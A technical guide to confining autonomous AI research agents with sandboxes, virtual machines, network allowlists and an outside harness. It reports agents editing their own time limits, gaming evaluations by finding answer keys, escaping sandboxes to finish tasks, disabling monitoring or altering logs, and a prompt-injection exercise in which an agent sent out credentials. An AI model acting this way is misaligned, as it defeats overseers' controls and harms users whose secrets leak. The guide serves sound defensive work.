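# Containing autonomous AI research agents: isolation, network allowlists and resource monitoring

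## What has to be confined, and where the boundary goes

An autonomous research agent is a language model that works on a scientific or technical problem for hours. It writes and runs code, fetches data, launches experiments and reads the results, and nobody approves the individual steps. Confining such an agent means restricting which files its code can read or change, which machines it can contact over a network, and how much processor time, memory, disk space and money it can use. Engineers call an environment with these restrictions a sandbox.

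Sandboxes are much older than language models. Browsers run web pages in them, and cloud companies run customers' programs in them. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) pointed out that nobody had designed the existing tools for AI, but advised against writing a new one from scratch. Engineers have mostly avoided doing so, and the containers and virtual machines that hold agents in 2026 are adapted from general-purpose software. An ordinary program does roughly the same thing on every run, so its operator can list in advance what it needs. That is harder to do for an agent, which picks each step after reading the result of the last one.

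Instead of confining the agent, a person could approve each of its actions. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, with roughly this approach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Approval also doesn't work for overnight runs, when nobody is there to give it.

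### The working cycle

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model replies with the name of a tool and what to do with it. The harness passes the request to the tool and sends the result, such as printed output or an error message, back to the model, which then chooses again. The guide to Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same loop. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or the harness reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to shutdown.

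In an invented example, an agent's task is to predict how swapping one amino acid for another changes a protein's stability, meaning how firmly it holds its folded shape. On one turn of the loop, the model asks to run a script that downloads 300 protein structures. The result shows that four downloads failed. The model rewrites the script on the next turn and starts training a small predictor on the one after that. The loop continues for 24 hours.

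Each of those commands starts at least one process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process cannot access the disk or the network directly. It sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request and carries it out. *Isolation Levels*, from the documentation for the research group METR's AI testing platform, explains that this layer matters because code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

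A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, but it still uses the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined the kernel version reported to code inside five sandbox products. The one ordinary container product reported exactly the host's version, while the three built on microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines, reported a different kernel.

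A proxy is a server outside the sandbox that forwards permitted requests and blocks the rest, usually by checking each destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access key, that a service uses to verify who is making a request. Anyone with a copy can use it, so it matters where the copies are kept.

### What happened when the AI Scientist ran without a sandbox

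*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early record of an unconfined research agent. By the team's own account, the system's code had minimal direct sandboxing. The system took machine-learning research from an idea to a written paper for less than $15 each. It started from a small working program, thought up variations, checked them against the literature index Semantic Scholar, and used a coding assistant called Aider to change the program and run experiments. If an experiment crashed or ran out of time, the system sent the error back to Aider for repair, up to four times. After a success, it planned the next experiment, up to five rounds in all.

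In one run, the system wrote an experiment that relaunched itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) at every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It occasionally imported Python libraries that the team did not recognize. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing with containers, storage limits, and restricted internet access, with an exception for Semantic Scholar.

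None of these episodes was an attack. The first two were common programming bugs that grew large because nobody was watching. The time limit was in a file the agent was allowed to edit, and to an agent working in a loop, a time-out is just another error to fix. Putting the limit where the agent couldn't change it would have prevented the problem.

The recommendation was sound, but it does not cover everything that happened. A container with no cap on the number of processes would still have let the relaunching code exhaust the host, and no container protects a limit stored in the agent's own working directory. A sandbox that made the whole template read-only would have prevented the bad edits, but it would also have prevented a useful one. The team had forgotten to create a results folder in one of its templates, and the agent noticed and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper.

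That was in 2024, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Operators now give agents far more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Confinement has also improved, at least where operators use it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents similar to OpenAI's Codex that run each task in a dedicated cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas. Every sandbox on METR's platform starts with no internet access.

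Elsewhere, isolation varies widely. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the projects it examined ran commands directly on the host, 45% used only a separate process, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a restricted format for compiled code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that as of July 2026 Codex and OpenHands had substantial sandboxing, Claude Code had an operating-system sandbox that users had to switch on, and Mistral Vibe had none. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox. Agents running under the conditions of 2024 are therefore still easy to find, although their models are now much stronger.

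### Four causes of harm

Which boundary helps depends on why the agent's code does damage.

The harm to be contained is usually accidental. AISI named agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as the primary current concern in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its August 2025 announcement of a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect. Accidental errors are not attempts to get around a barrier, so almost any barrier will work if it protects the resource at risk. Even a plain container with caps on memory, disk and process count prevents most accidental damage. Containment usually fails because nobody thought to cap a particular resource.

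Instructions hidden in fetched text are a different problem, which researchers call prompt injection. A model receives web pages, papers and software documentation through the same channel as its task, and it can mistake a planted sentence for an instruction. Training has made this rarer. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases, and a research agent may read thousands of documents by strangers in one run.

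A separate kernel does little when an agent uses its ordinary permissions on someone else's behalf. Limiting egress (traffic that leaves the sandbox) and keeping secrets out of the sandbox do much more. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 tries the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the text came from the user, a filter looking for suspicious commands had nothing to flag. The agent could read the credentials file and send data anywhere, and Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outgoing request and keeping the file out of reach would have prevented the theft.

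An agent graded on a number may also find a way to raise it without doing the work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported such behavior in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Anthropic has watched Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognize a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Agents can do all of this with permitted tools, inside the strongest virtual machine. The useful boundary separates the agent from protected files: the tests, the grader, the resource limits and the logs. Network limits also help when the answers are online.

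The fourth cause is a deliberate attempt to escape. An evaluator may have asked the model to try, since AISI runs tests of that ability. The model may be following a planted instruction. Or it may have goals of its own that the sandbox obstructs, a case for which AISI is researching defenses in advance. The strength of the isolation decides the outcome only when the attempt is deliberate, because the model is then searching for flaws in it. A separate kernel helps a lot, as do installing security updates quickly and using a harness that treats everything coming out of the sandbox as hostile.

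The last two causes are less distinct than they look. Anthropic also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox "helpfully", to finish their task. A model can escape without any hostile aim if an obstacle blocks its goal, so assuming that a model means well doesn't justify a weak boundary.

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers, and notes that the same limit can protect against all three. If a credential never enters the sandbox, it can't leak from there, whoever or whatever is behind the attempt, so the operator doesn't need to diagnose the cause first. This is the main advantage of environmental limits over training and filters, which only make harm less likely. The main weakness of environmental limits, according to METR, is that isolation restricts where the agent can go but not what it does. A run can stay within every limit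 and still produce fabricated results.

### Three axes of isolation

The sandboxing protocol that AISI published with its toolkit classifies an agent's isolation along three axes rather than giving a single overall rating. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host covers how well the setup prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it. Network covers how the model can interact with outside systems, including the internet.

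Each axis has numbered levels, and a setup's label gives a letter and a number for each axis. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, for instance, label the situation they study T0.H2.N2. By this they mean an operator who trusts its own machines but doesn't fully trust the code it runs on them, such as Python that an agent wrote. They don't cover machines shared by several customers, leaks through processor timing, or attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. An operator worried about any of these needs other evidence, even if its setup has the same label.

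Nearly all the protection against a research agent has to come from the host and network axes. Restricting tools is easy and effective when a model only has to answer questions or look things up, but the protein-stability agent has to write and run arbitrary Python, and a model that can do that can build most of the tools an operator might withhold. To cover a range of needs on the host side, the toolkit has one plugin for ordinary Docker containers, one for Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) and one for full virtual machines under a system called Proxmox, which AISI intends for high-risk evaluations.

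METR groups these choices into two levels, "standard" and "strict". At "standard", a sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task sets its own network access. At "strict", the container runs without special privileges on a runtime that separates it from the host's kernel. It can reach only the network destinations that the person launching the run has listed, and the task cannot add to that list. If any part of "strict" is unavailable, the platform does not start the run.

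Three separate scales show which part of the isolation an exception weakens, although two levels are easier to use correctly and most people launching a run would rather not think about the choice. METR's hardened runtimes cannot pass a GPU through to the sandbox, so a task that requires one needs an exception. Its GPU container then runs on the host's kernel but keeps the rest of the "strict" settings. On AISI's scales, this weakens the host grade and leaves the network grade unchanged, so the operator can see where to compensate. METR suggests cutting internet access, monitoring more tightly, adding human approvals, or using a dedicated machine.

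### The harness outside the sandbox, or inside it

Wherever the boundary goes, the harness has to sit on one side of it.

Inspect keeps the harness outside the sandbox, on the operator's side, where it receives the model's replies. When a reply contains a shell command, the harness sends the command into the sandbox and reads back the output. AISI's first argument for this design is security, since Inspect initiates everything that happens inside the sandbox. The design also lets the API key for model calls stay with the harness. The sandbox doesn't need a network connection to reach the model, so the operator can turn its network off completely. The agent's code cannot reach the logs and spending counters, and the harness can still shut the sandbox down if it freezes or fills its disk.

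In this layout, setting up a sandbox does not move the tools into it, as AISI's current documentation page, *Sandboxing*, explains. A tool's code runs in the evaluation process, and only the work it explicitly requests through the sandbox interface runs in the container. Switching off the container's network therefore leaves Inspect's web search tool working. Suppose a researcher writes a "fetch structure" tool for the protein-stability agent that downloads whatever is at a web address the model supplies. Unless the tool makes the request from inside the sandbox, it bypasses the sandbox's network limits and uses the operator's own access.

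METR warns that some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the operator's network rules don't apply. It advises treating the decision to enable such a tool as granting network access. The harness also has to read whatever the sandbox returns, and AISI is considering the possibility that a future agent will use that output to attack Inspect's Python code.

The opposite layout puts everything, including the harness, inside the boundary. Anthropic's deployment documentation for Claude Code assumes this layout, and a University of Cambridge guide sets it up with a microVM that contains the project's files and little else from the host. The argument for it is coverage. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all the relevant effects. An agent called IronClaw, for example, confines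 the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools over a common protocol. Another agent, NemoClaw, starts entirely inside a sandbox, which removes most of that concern because researchers don't have to remember to route each new tool correctly.

But the harness must reach the model, so the sandbox needs at least one opening. The harness must also prove who is paying, so the Cambridge setup keeps the login token on the host. Even a narrow opening can reveal a good deal to an agent. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw entirely inside a sandbox and at first blocked all outside traffic except through internal proxies to the model services. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the operator's full name, part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of the team's research. Domain names in the network configuration and in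 security certificates had revealed the institute's name.

Anthropic has tried both layouts in one product. The first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for desktop office work, ran the whole loop inside a virtual machine. The advantage was that no outside process could grant an exception, but any failure while the virtual machine was starting left the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept running code inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still enforced file and network limits on that code.

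The outside layout is the better default for long unattended research. The spending counter, the log and the off switch must keep working whatever the agent does, which is hard to guarantee if they share a sandbox with it. This layout works only if every tool that accesses files or the network does so through the sandbox, and someone has to check each tool for this.

### What the protein-stability agent needs

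The operator of the protein-stability agent can now draw the boundary, starting with a list of what the work requires. Access to anything not on the list stays blocked.

| Need | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read-only training measurements; starting code; a writable workspace on 200 GB of disk | Held-out measurements, grader, resource limits, logs, all other files on the host |
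| Destinations | UniProt (protein sequences), the Protein Data Bank (structures), Semantic Scholar (papers), a mirror of Python packages | The rest of the internet and the operator's internal network |
| Compute | 8 CPU cores, 64 GB of memory, one GPU | Other machines and job queues; the counter for $300 of model calls |
| Credentials | None | The model key, which the harness holds, and any database key, which a proxy adds |
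| Lifetime | 24 hours, then deletion of the sandbox | The clock that ends the run |
| Outputs | Predictions, code and a written report in one folder | The copy that the harness takes, which a person or program checks before anybody uses it |

A first allowlist usually contains mistakes. AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task, and the same is true of network destinations. METR's platform gives no warning when a needed host is missing, so the only sign is failed connections inside the run. A short trial run is an easy way to find missing hosts, with a person reviewing the refused connections and deciding which to allow. The agent can request additions in its report but should not be able to make them itself.

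Some rows also conflict, most clearly over the GPU. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warned in 2017 that GPU drivers have a very complicated attack surface and unavoidably need low-level access to hardware, and METR's exception shows that the problem remains. If the agent trains only small predictors, the operator might do without the GPU and accept slower experiments. If the agent needs large protein models, the operator should give it a machine that holds nothing else of value.

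File size matters for the output row because Inspect, by default, does not read files larger than 100 MB out of a sandbox. The limit is meant to catch errors by the model. Predictions and a report are well under it, but the weights of a trained protein model may exceed it, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to keep the weights as a result or delete them with the sandbox.

The least obvious conflict is between files and destinations. The first row keeps the agent from seeing the measurements that determine its score. If those measurements come from a published study, the agent may well be able to find the study through Semantic Scholar, which the second row allows, and read the numbers in a table or supplement. Neither a kernel boundary nor a spending cap prevents this. The operator can grade the agent on unpublished measurements, or check which papers and database records the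 agent opened before believing a high score.

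## Isolating the agent's code from the machine

The protein-stability agent's script opens a file of measurements by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Each isolation method changes what happens to these calls. Some let the host's kernel handle them but add checks, so a flaw in that kernel can still give the code control of the host. Others send them to a second, expendable kernel.

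Engineers mostly use five methods to isolate an agent's code. From weakest to strongest, they are operating-system sandboxes, containers, user-space kernels, microVMs and full virtual machines. The order is only approximate. *SideKernel*, for instance, treats how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, as an open research question.

### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, under rules that the kernel enforces. Claude Code uses bubblewrap for this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Seatbelt checks its rules when the code tries to access something. Bubblewrap builds a private view of the file system before the code starts, containing only chosen directories, some of them read-only. When the code opens a file, the kernel looks up the path in that view, so anything left out appears not to exist.

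Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, which puts a whole program under the same restrictions. It protects risky files in a project, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, on macOS this protection extends to repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect any that appear later.

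Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to one shell command at a time. The command, and any program it starts, can read and write in the current working directory but cannot change files elsewhere, and its network traffic has to go through a proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure attacks prevented, but users had been approving nearly every request, so the prompts the sandbox removed were probably not giving much protection.

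The per-command sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file-editing tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), which all run directly on the host. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended runs, and advises running the entire Claude Code process inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

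These sandboxes are attractive because they add almost no overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds one from system-call filters and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and the network. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a database ran at full speed inside it. But the sandboxed code still runs on the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats they address, and they recommend microVMs where hostile code from several customers shares a machine.

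### Containers

A system call from a container also goes to the host's kernel. Several Linux features then determine what the call can do.

Namespaces, which Bubblewrap also uses, determine what the code can see. Each type of namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one thing, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. The user namespace maps accounts inside the container to different accounts on the host, so the container's root (administrator) account can correspond to a host account with no special rights.

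Linux splits root's power into separate permissions called capabilities, such as permission to mount a file system or to accept connections on a low-numbered network port. A container can run without most or all of them.

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, blocks whole types of call before the kernel carries them out. It can block every attempt to load a kernel module, but it cannot filter by file name, so rules about particular files have to be set elsewhere. The simplest such rule is to make the root file system read-only, which stops the code from changing the container's programs and system settings, and to give the code a separate writable folder for its work.

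*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) provides a complete container setup for a single developer's machine. The setup uses Podman, an alternative to Docker that does not need a privileged background service.

| Setting | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Rootless Podman | Starts the container from an ordinary account, so code that breaks out does not arrive as root | The container still uses the host's kernel |
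| User 1001 in a user namespace | Gives the agent its own account number, which the host's firewall can recognize whatever happens inside the container | Any host file this account can read is exposed after an escape |
| `--read-only` | Makes the container's root file system unchangeable | Scripts need a writable workspace and temporary folder |
| `--cap-drop=ALL` | Removes every capability | Some system installers fail, so packages should be in the image beforehand |
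| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | Stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program | Tools such as `sudo` stop working |
| `--pids-limit=200` | Allows at most 200 processes and threads at once | Numerical libraries that start many threads can reach the cap |
| Fixed memory and CPU budget | Stops the container from exhausting the host | The right values depend on the task |
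| Read-only copy of the host's code | The agent clones the code and edits the clone; the developer later fetches the changes by hand | The agent can read everything in the shared folder |
| Temporary permission on the GPU's device files | Ends GPU access when the session ends | A flaw in the GPU driver still exposes the host |

Winninger's list does not include a system-call filter. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives a similar configuration for Kubernetes that explicitly turns on the default filter. It also identifies the container image by its hash, so nobody can silently replace the image, and stops Kubernetes from placing a credential inside the container, as it otherwise would.

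Giving an agent access to the host's Docker service can undo this isolation. Agents often need to build their own containers, and sharing the host's service is a shortcut, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that it would give the agent full access to the user's environment.

### A user-space kernel: gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a substitute for the Linux kernel between the code and the host. The substitute, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program without special privileges that reimplements most Linux system calls. When the script opens a file, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry. If the file is on the host, *G-Fuzz* (2024) explains, the Sentry has to go through a second process, the Gofer, which handles all access to the host's file system. A filter also limits the system calls that the Sentry itself can make. Code that takes over the Sentry therefore still has only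 a small part of the host's kernel to attack.

Because of that small part, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below a virtual machine's. It also notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker because it lacks some system calls. This could be a nuisance for a research agent, which may install an obscure scientific package halfway through a run and get an error caused by a missing system call rather than by the package.

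gVisor also slows some operations. In a health-care deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reading by roughly 20 to 40%. Neither mattered there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's reply. The slower reads would noticeably delay an agent that repeatedly reads a large training set from disk.

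### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own Linux kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the script's system calls. To read data, the guest kernel requests a numbered block from a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, fetches that block from a disk image. The host's kernel never processes the script's file names or most of its other requests. To escape, the script has to exploit a flaw in the monitor, the virtual devices or the host's support for virtualization.

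Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for Lambda, provides few virtual devices. It includes network and disk devices but, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), does not support USB, GPUs or the PCI connections that most expansion cards use. *Tracekit Box* (2026) chose it as the strongest isolation option that still starts quickly enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Kata Containers runs each ordinary container inside a small virtual machine, so existing container tools keep working.

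*Tide* (2026) calls microVMs the sandbox of choice on hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B. These platforms run many customers' agents on the same host, and if the agents shared a kernel, it would be the only barrier between customers. An operator running one agent on its own machine has less at stake but still needs to protect the host.

A separate kernel also does not protect a folder that the operator shares with the agent. Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, can give the agent direct write access to a project folder on the host, and Docker's documentation says this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's file system. If the agent changes a build script and the user later runs it, the script runs on the host with the user's permissions. Clone mode instead shares the repository read-only and has the agent work on a copy.

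### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine handles system calls the same way as a microVM, but it imitates a complete computer and can run an unmodified operating system. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents KVM-Agent, which gives a coding agent administrator rights inside an Ubuntu virtual machine with a desktop. The agent can install a compiler or repair a broken dependency without asking permission, while the user controls the virtual machine from the host. The setup leaves out shared folders, access to the host's container service and direct access to physical devices, because each would open another path to the host.

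Nagashima assumes that the agent may take over the entire guest system. The guest's firewall blocks local devices, but an agent with administrator rights can switch it off. Any network limit that must still work after a takeover therefore has to be on the host.

A full virtual machine usually has more virtual devices than a microVM, and each one adds code that an attacker can search for flaws, so it is not clearly safer. But it supports hardware and operating systems that microVMs do not.

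### What stronger isolation costs

Published startup times can mislead because they do not all measure the same thing. The first column of the table below gives rough figures from Wang and Zheng. The second comes from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which tested several systems on one machine as competitors to its own product, Edera.

| Method | Approximate startup time | Time to a running container |
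|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | Not tested |
| Docker | 300 ms | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 0.68 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 2.4 s |
| Kata Containers | Not listed | 1.9 s |

Firecracker starts faster than Docker in the first column but is the slowest system in the second. *Goldilocks Isolation* explains that its measurement includes everything up to a running container, whereas the usual Firecracker figure covers only the virtual machine's boot. For full virtual machines, *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) cites start and stop times measured in seconds.

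Startup time matters a great deal when a tool creates a new sandbox for every command, but hardly at all when an agent keeps one sandbox for 24 hours, since even 2.4 seconds is about 0.003% of that run.

Isolation barely slows pure calculation. In a test that searched for prime numbers, *Goldilocks Isolation* found a difference of less than 1% between Docker, gVisor and Kata on the same setup. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because the software that managed its containers used the assigned processors badly. Programs that make many system calls slow down more. A web-server test took 15 milliseconds on Docker and 220 on gVisor. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes a website build that took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a microVM. The author attributes the difference to noise, and this is one comparison on a vendor's blog,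 but it suggests that a microVM need not slow a build noticeably.

Memory use is the larger drawback, at least for operators who run many sandboxes. *Quark* (2023) measured 184 MB of overhead for a nearly empty Kata sandbox. Virtual machines also tend to receive memory in 2 MB blocks instead of 4 KB ones, which is faster but leaves parts of many blocks unused. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code working on software tasks and found that the larger blocks increased memory use by 23% on average.

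MicroVMs can also perform worse on rented machines. A rented cloud server is often a virtual machine already, so a microVM inside it has to go through the cloud provider's virtualization layer as well as its own. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting increased container startup time by 114% and cut the throughput of programs with heavy disk or network use by a factor of up to 4.3.

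### Four kinds of sandbox at DeepSeek

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek lets its researchers choose a sandbox for each job. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

FnCall, the lightest of the four options, runs short, stateless jobs such as compiling code, checking answers to programming puzzles or timing a GPU routine. It uses containers that are already running. Ordinary containers serve software engineering and general tool use. Firecracker microVMs are for security tasks and for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Full virtual machines run Android and other complete operating systems, as well as programs that need graphics. Researchers have to know which option suits the job, because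 the platform does not choose for them.

DeepSeek has stably run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, which Huang and colleagues report as observed loads, not limits. So many fit because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. About 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. MicroVMs need more memory than containers, partly because the host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same file data. Letting the guests share one copy reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test.

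DSec runs FnCall and the 3,200 containers inside virtual machines, which add a barrier between the agents' code and the hardware. DeepSeek accepts the extra memory use, although it has strong reasons to save memory. The report describes an agent that crashed a kernel with an ordinary text search over the whole file system. The search reached the kernel's own status files and triggered a bug. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel.

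### GPUs

Research agents often need a GPU, which makes operators more likely to use containers. Programs normally reach a GPU through device files, which connect them to the manufacturer's driver in the kernel. Giving a container these files is easy but exposes the host's driver directly to the container's code. Winninger accepts this risk only when the agent needs the GPU, because he found that passing the GPU to a virtual machine was too much trouble on a developer's laptop. His system runs other work in virtual machines.

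The middle options, Firecracker and gVisor, help little when the agent needs a GPU. Firecracker does not support GPUs. gVisor has a feature for them, but Winninger describes it as experimental and behind the current drivers.

A full virtual machine can take exclusive control of a physical GPU, which is called passthrough. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes the guest first rather than the host. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), companies typically use passthrough when they process confidential data on GPUs. The host can't use the card while the virtual machine runs. Passthrough also lets the guest control a real device, which is why Nagashima left it out of KVM-Agent.

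When several runs have to share a GPU, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide the card in hardware. Each part gets its own memory, processing units and share of the cache (*GPU-Virt-Bench*, 2025). The parts come in fixed sizes, and only certain data-center and high-end workstation cards have the feature. DSec uses it to time several GPU programs at once without interference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists research on flaws in this isolation, along with other GPU attacks. Such attacks typically require the attacker and the victim to have access to the same GPU, so an operator can avoid most of them by giving each run a whole card.

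### When a container is enough

In a blog post, Docker argues that containers are the wrong tool for autonomous agents. It says containers suited code that a team had written and reviewed before running it, whereas an autonomous agent installs packages nobody chose and runs commands nobody has read. The agent may also need its own container service, which is hard to provide safely inside a container. Containers share the host's kernel, so, as Podala Narasimha argues, a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a microVM product, but the facts about the shared kernel are not in dispute.

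The danger is more than theoretical, since AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* measured agents breaking out of misconfigured or vulnerable containers.

But whether a container is adequate depends on what an escape would expose. Docker's post itself accepts hardened containers for agents whose steps a developer reviews. A container is also enough on a machine that holds nothing else of value, or inside a virtual machine, as at DeepSeek. In both cases the container only has to prevent accidents and keep the work tidy, because another boundary deals with escapes. A container is a poor choice for an unattended agent on a researcher's own computer, next to private files and saved passwords, because the safety of everything on the machine then depends on one kernel having no flaw that a capable model can find.

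### Protecting the supervisor: Airlock

A virtual machine may still not be enough if the program that enforces the rules runs on the same host as the agent, because an agent that escapes to the host could change the rules or the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) treats this as a serious possibility, citing recent incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and some disabled monitoring or altered logs.

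Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, meaning the processor prevents even the host's operating system from reading their memory. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. When its code opens a shared file or contacts a server, the request goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the rules, adds any credential needed and logs the operation. These checks still apply if the agent takes over its own kernel, and even if the host is working with it. They depend on the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software all being sound. Airlock also cannot stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow.

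The design slowed most file operations by no more than 14%, but for small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues, throughput fell by 35% and each write took 2.5 times as long. Latency for small messages worsened by under 15%, according to the summary of the results, though the shortest messages were slightly faster than in the comparison setup. Bandwidth fell by 51 to 70%. Across 12 agent tasks, the average time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of that time waiting for the model.

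Even the reduced bandwidth, at least 4 gigabits per second, is far more than an agent needs to download protein structures. The obstacle is hardware. Processors with the required Arm features were not yet available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured a prototype with 3 GB of memory on a small development board. They did not test GPU workloads. For now, Airlock is a design for operators to watch, though they can approximate part of it by keeping the supervisor and its logs on a separate physical machine.

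### The choice for the protein-stability agent

The protein-stability agent should run in a full virtual machine with the GPU passed through to it. It works unattended for 24 hours, writes its own code and installs packages written by strangers, so the host's kernel should not be the only barrier. The GPU rules out Firecracker and may not work under gVisor. A full virtual machine starts slowly and uses a lot of memory, but this matters little for a single sandbox with 64 GB. The agent needs the GPU for the whole run, so it doesn't matter that the host can't use it.

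The operator should reserve the virtual disk's full size in advance, because Nagashima warns that disks that grow on demand can fill the host's storage. The training measurements go on a second disk, which the virtual machine can read but not write to. The virtual machine shares no folder or clipboard with the host.

Inside the virtual machine, the agent's code runs in a rootless container with most of Winninger's settings. The process cap probably has to be higher than 200, since training on 8 cores can start many threads. This second layer is for accidents, such as a script deleting the wrong files or starting too many processes. The small program that receives the harness's commands runs outside the container, so it can keep working when such an accident happens.

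Many research groups would find it easier to rent a GPU server in the cloud for a day. If the server is a virtual machine, the provider has already set up GPU passthrough, and the operator only has to add the container, keep everything else of value off the server and delete the server afterward. A group with a spare workstation can do much the same with it, but has to wipe and reinstall it after each run. If early tests show that the agent can do without the GPU, a Firecracker microVM is the better choice.

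## Limiting network access to approved destinations

The virtual machine keeps the protein-stability agent's code off the host, but the agent still has to download sequences, structures, papers and Python packages. The operator needs to permit those downloads and block all other network traffic. How precisely a filter can do this depends on how much of each request it can inspect.

### The path of one request

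Suppose the agent's script fetches an enzyme's entry from a protein database over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, HTTP. The request has a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it, and a URL, which combines the database's host name with a path to the entry.

Without a proxy, the request goes through four steps:

1. The sandbox asks a DNS server, which works like a phone book for the internet, for the numerical IP address that belongs to the host name. The DNS server receives the name but not the path. It can refuse to answer, though this doesn't stop a script that already has the address.
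2. The sandbox opens a connection to that address. A firewall on the way can check the address, the port (443 for HTTPS) and the transport protocol, but the host name does not appear at this stage.
3. The sandbox and the database set up TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses. The sandbox's opening message normally contains the host name in readable form, because many websites can share one address and the server has to know which of them the client wants.
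4. The script sends the method, the path and any attached data in encrypted form. Only the database can read them.

With a proxy, the script first sends the proxy the destination's host name and port. The proxy checks the name against the allowlist, looks up the address, connects, and then passes the encrypted data back and forth. The sandbox no longer needs DNS, so the operator can and should block it. According to *Tracekit Box*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot because the network filter did not cover DNS lookups.

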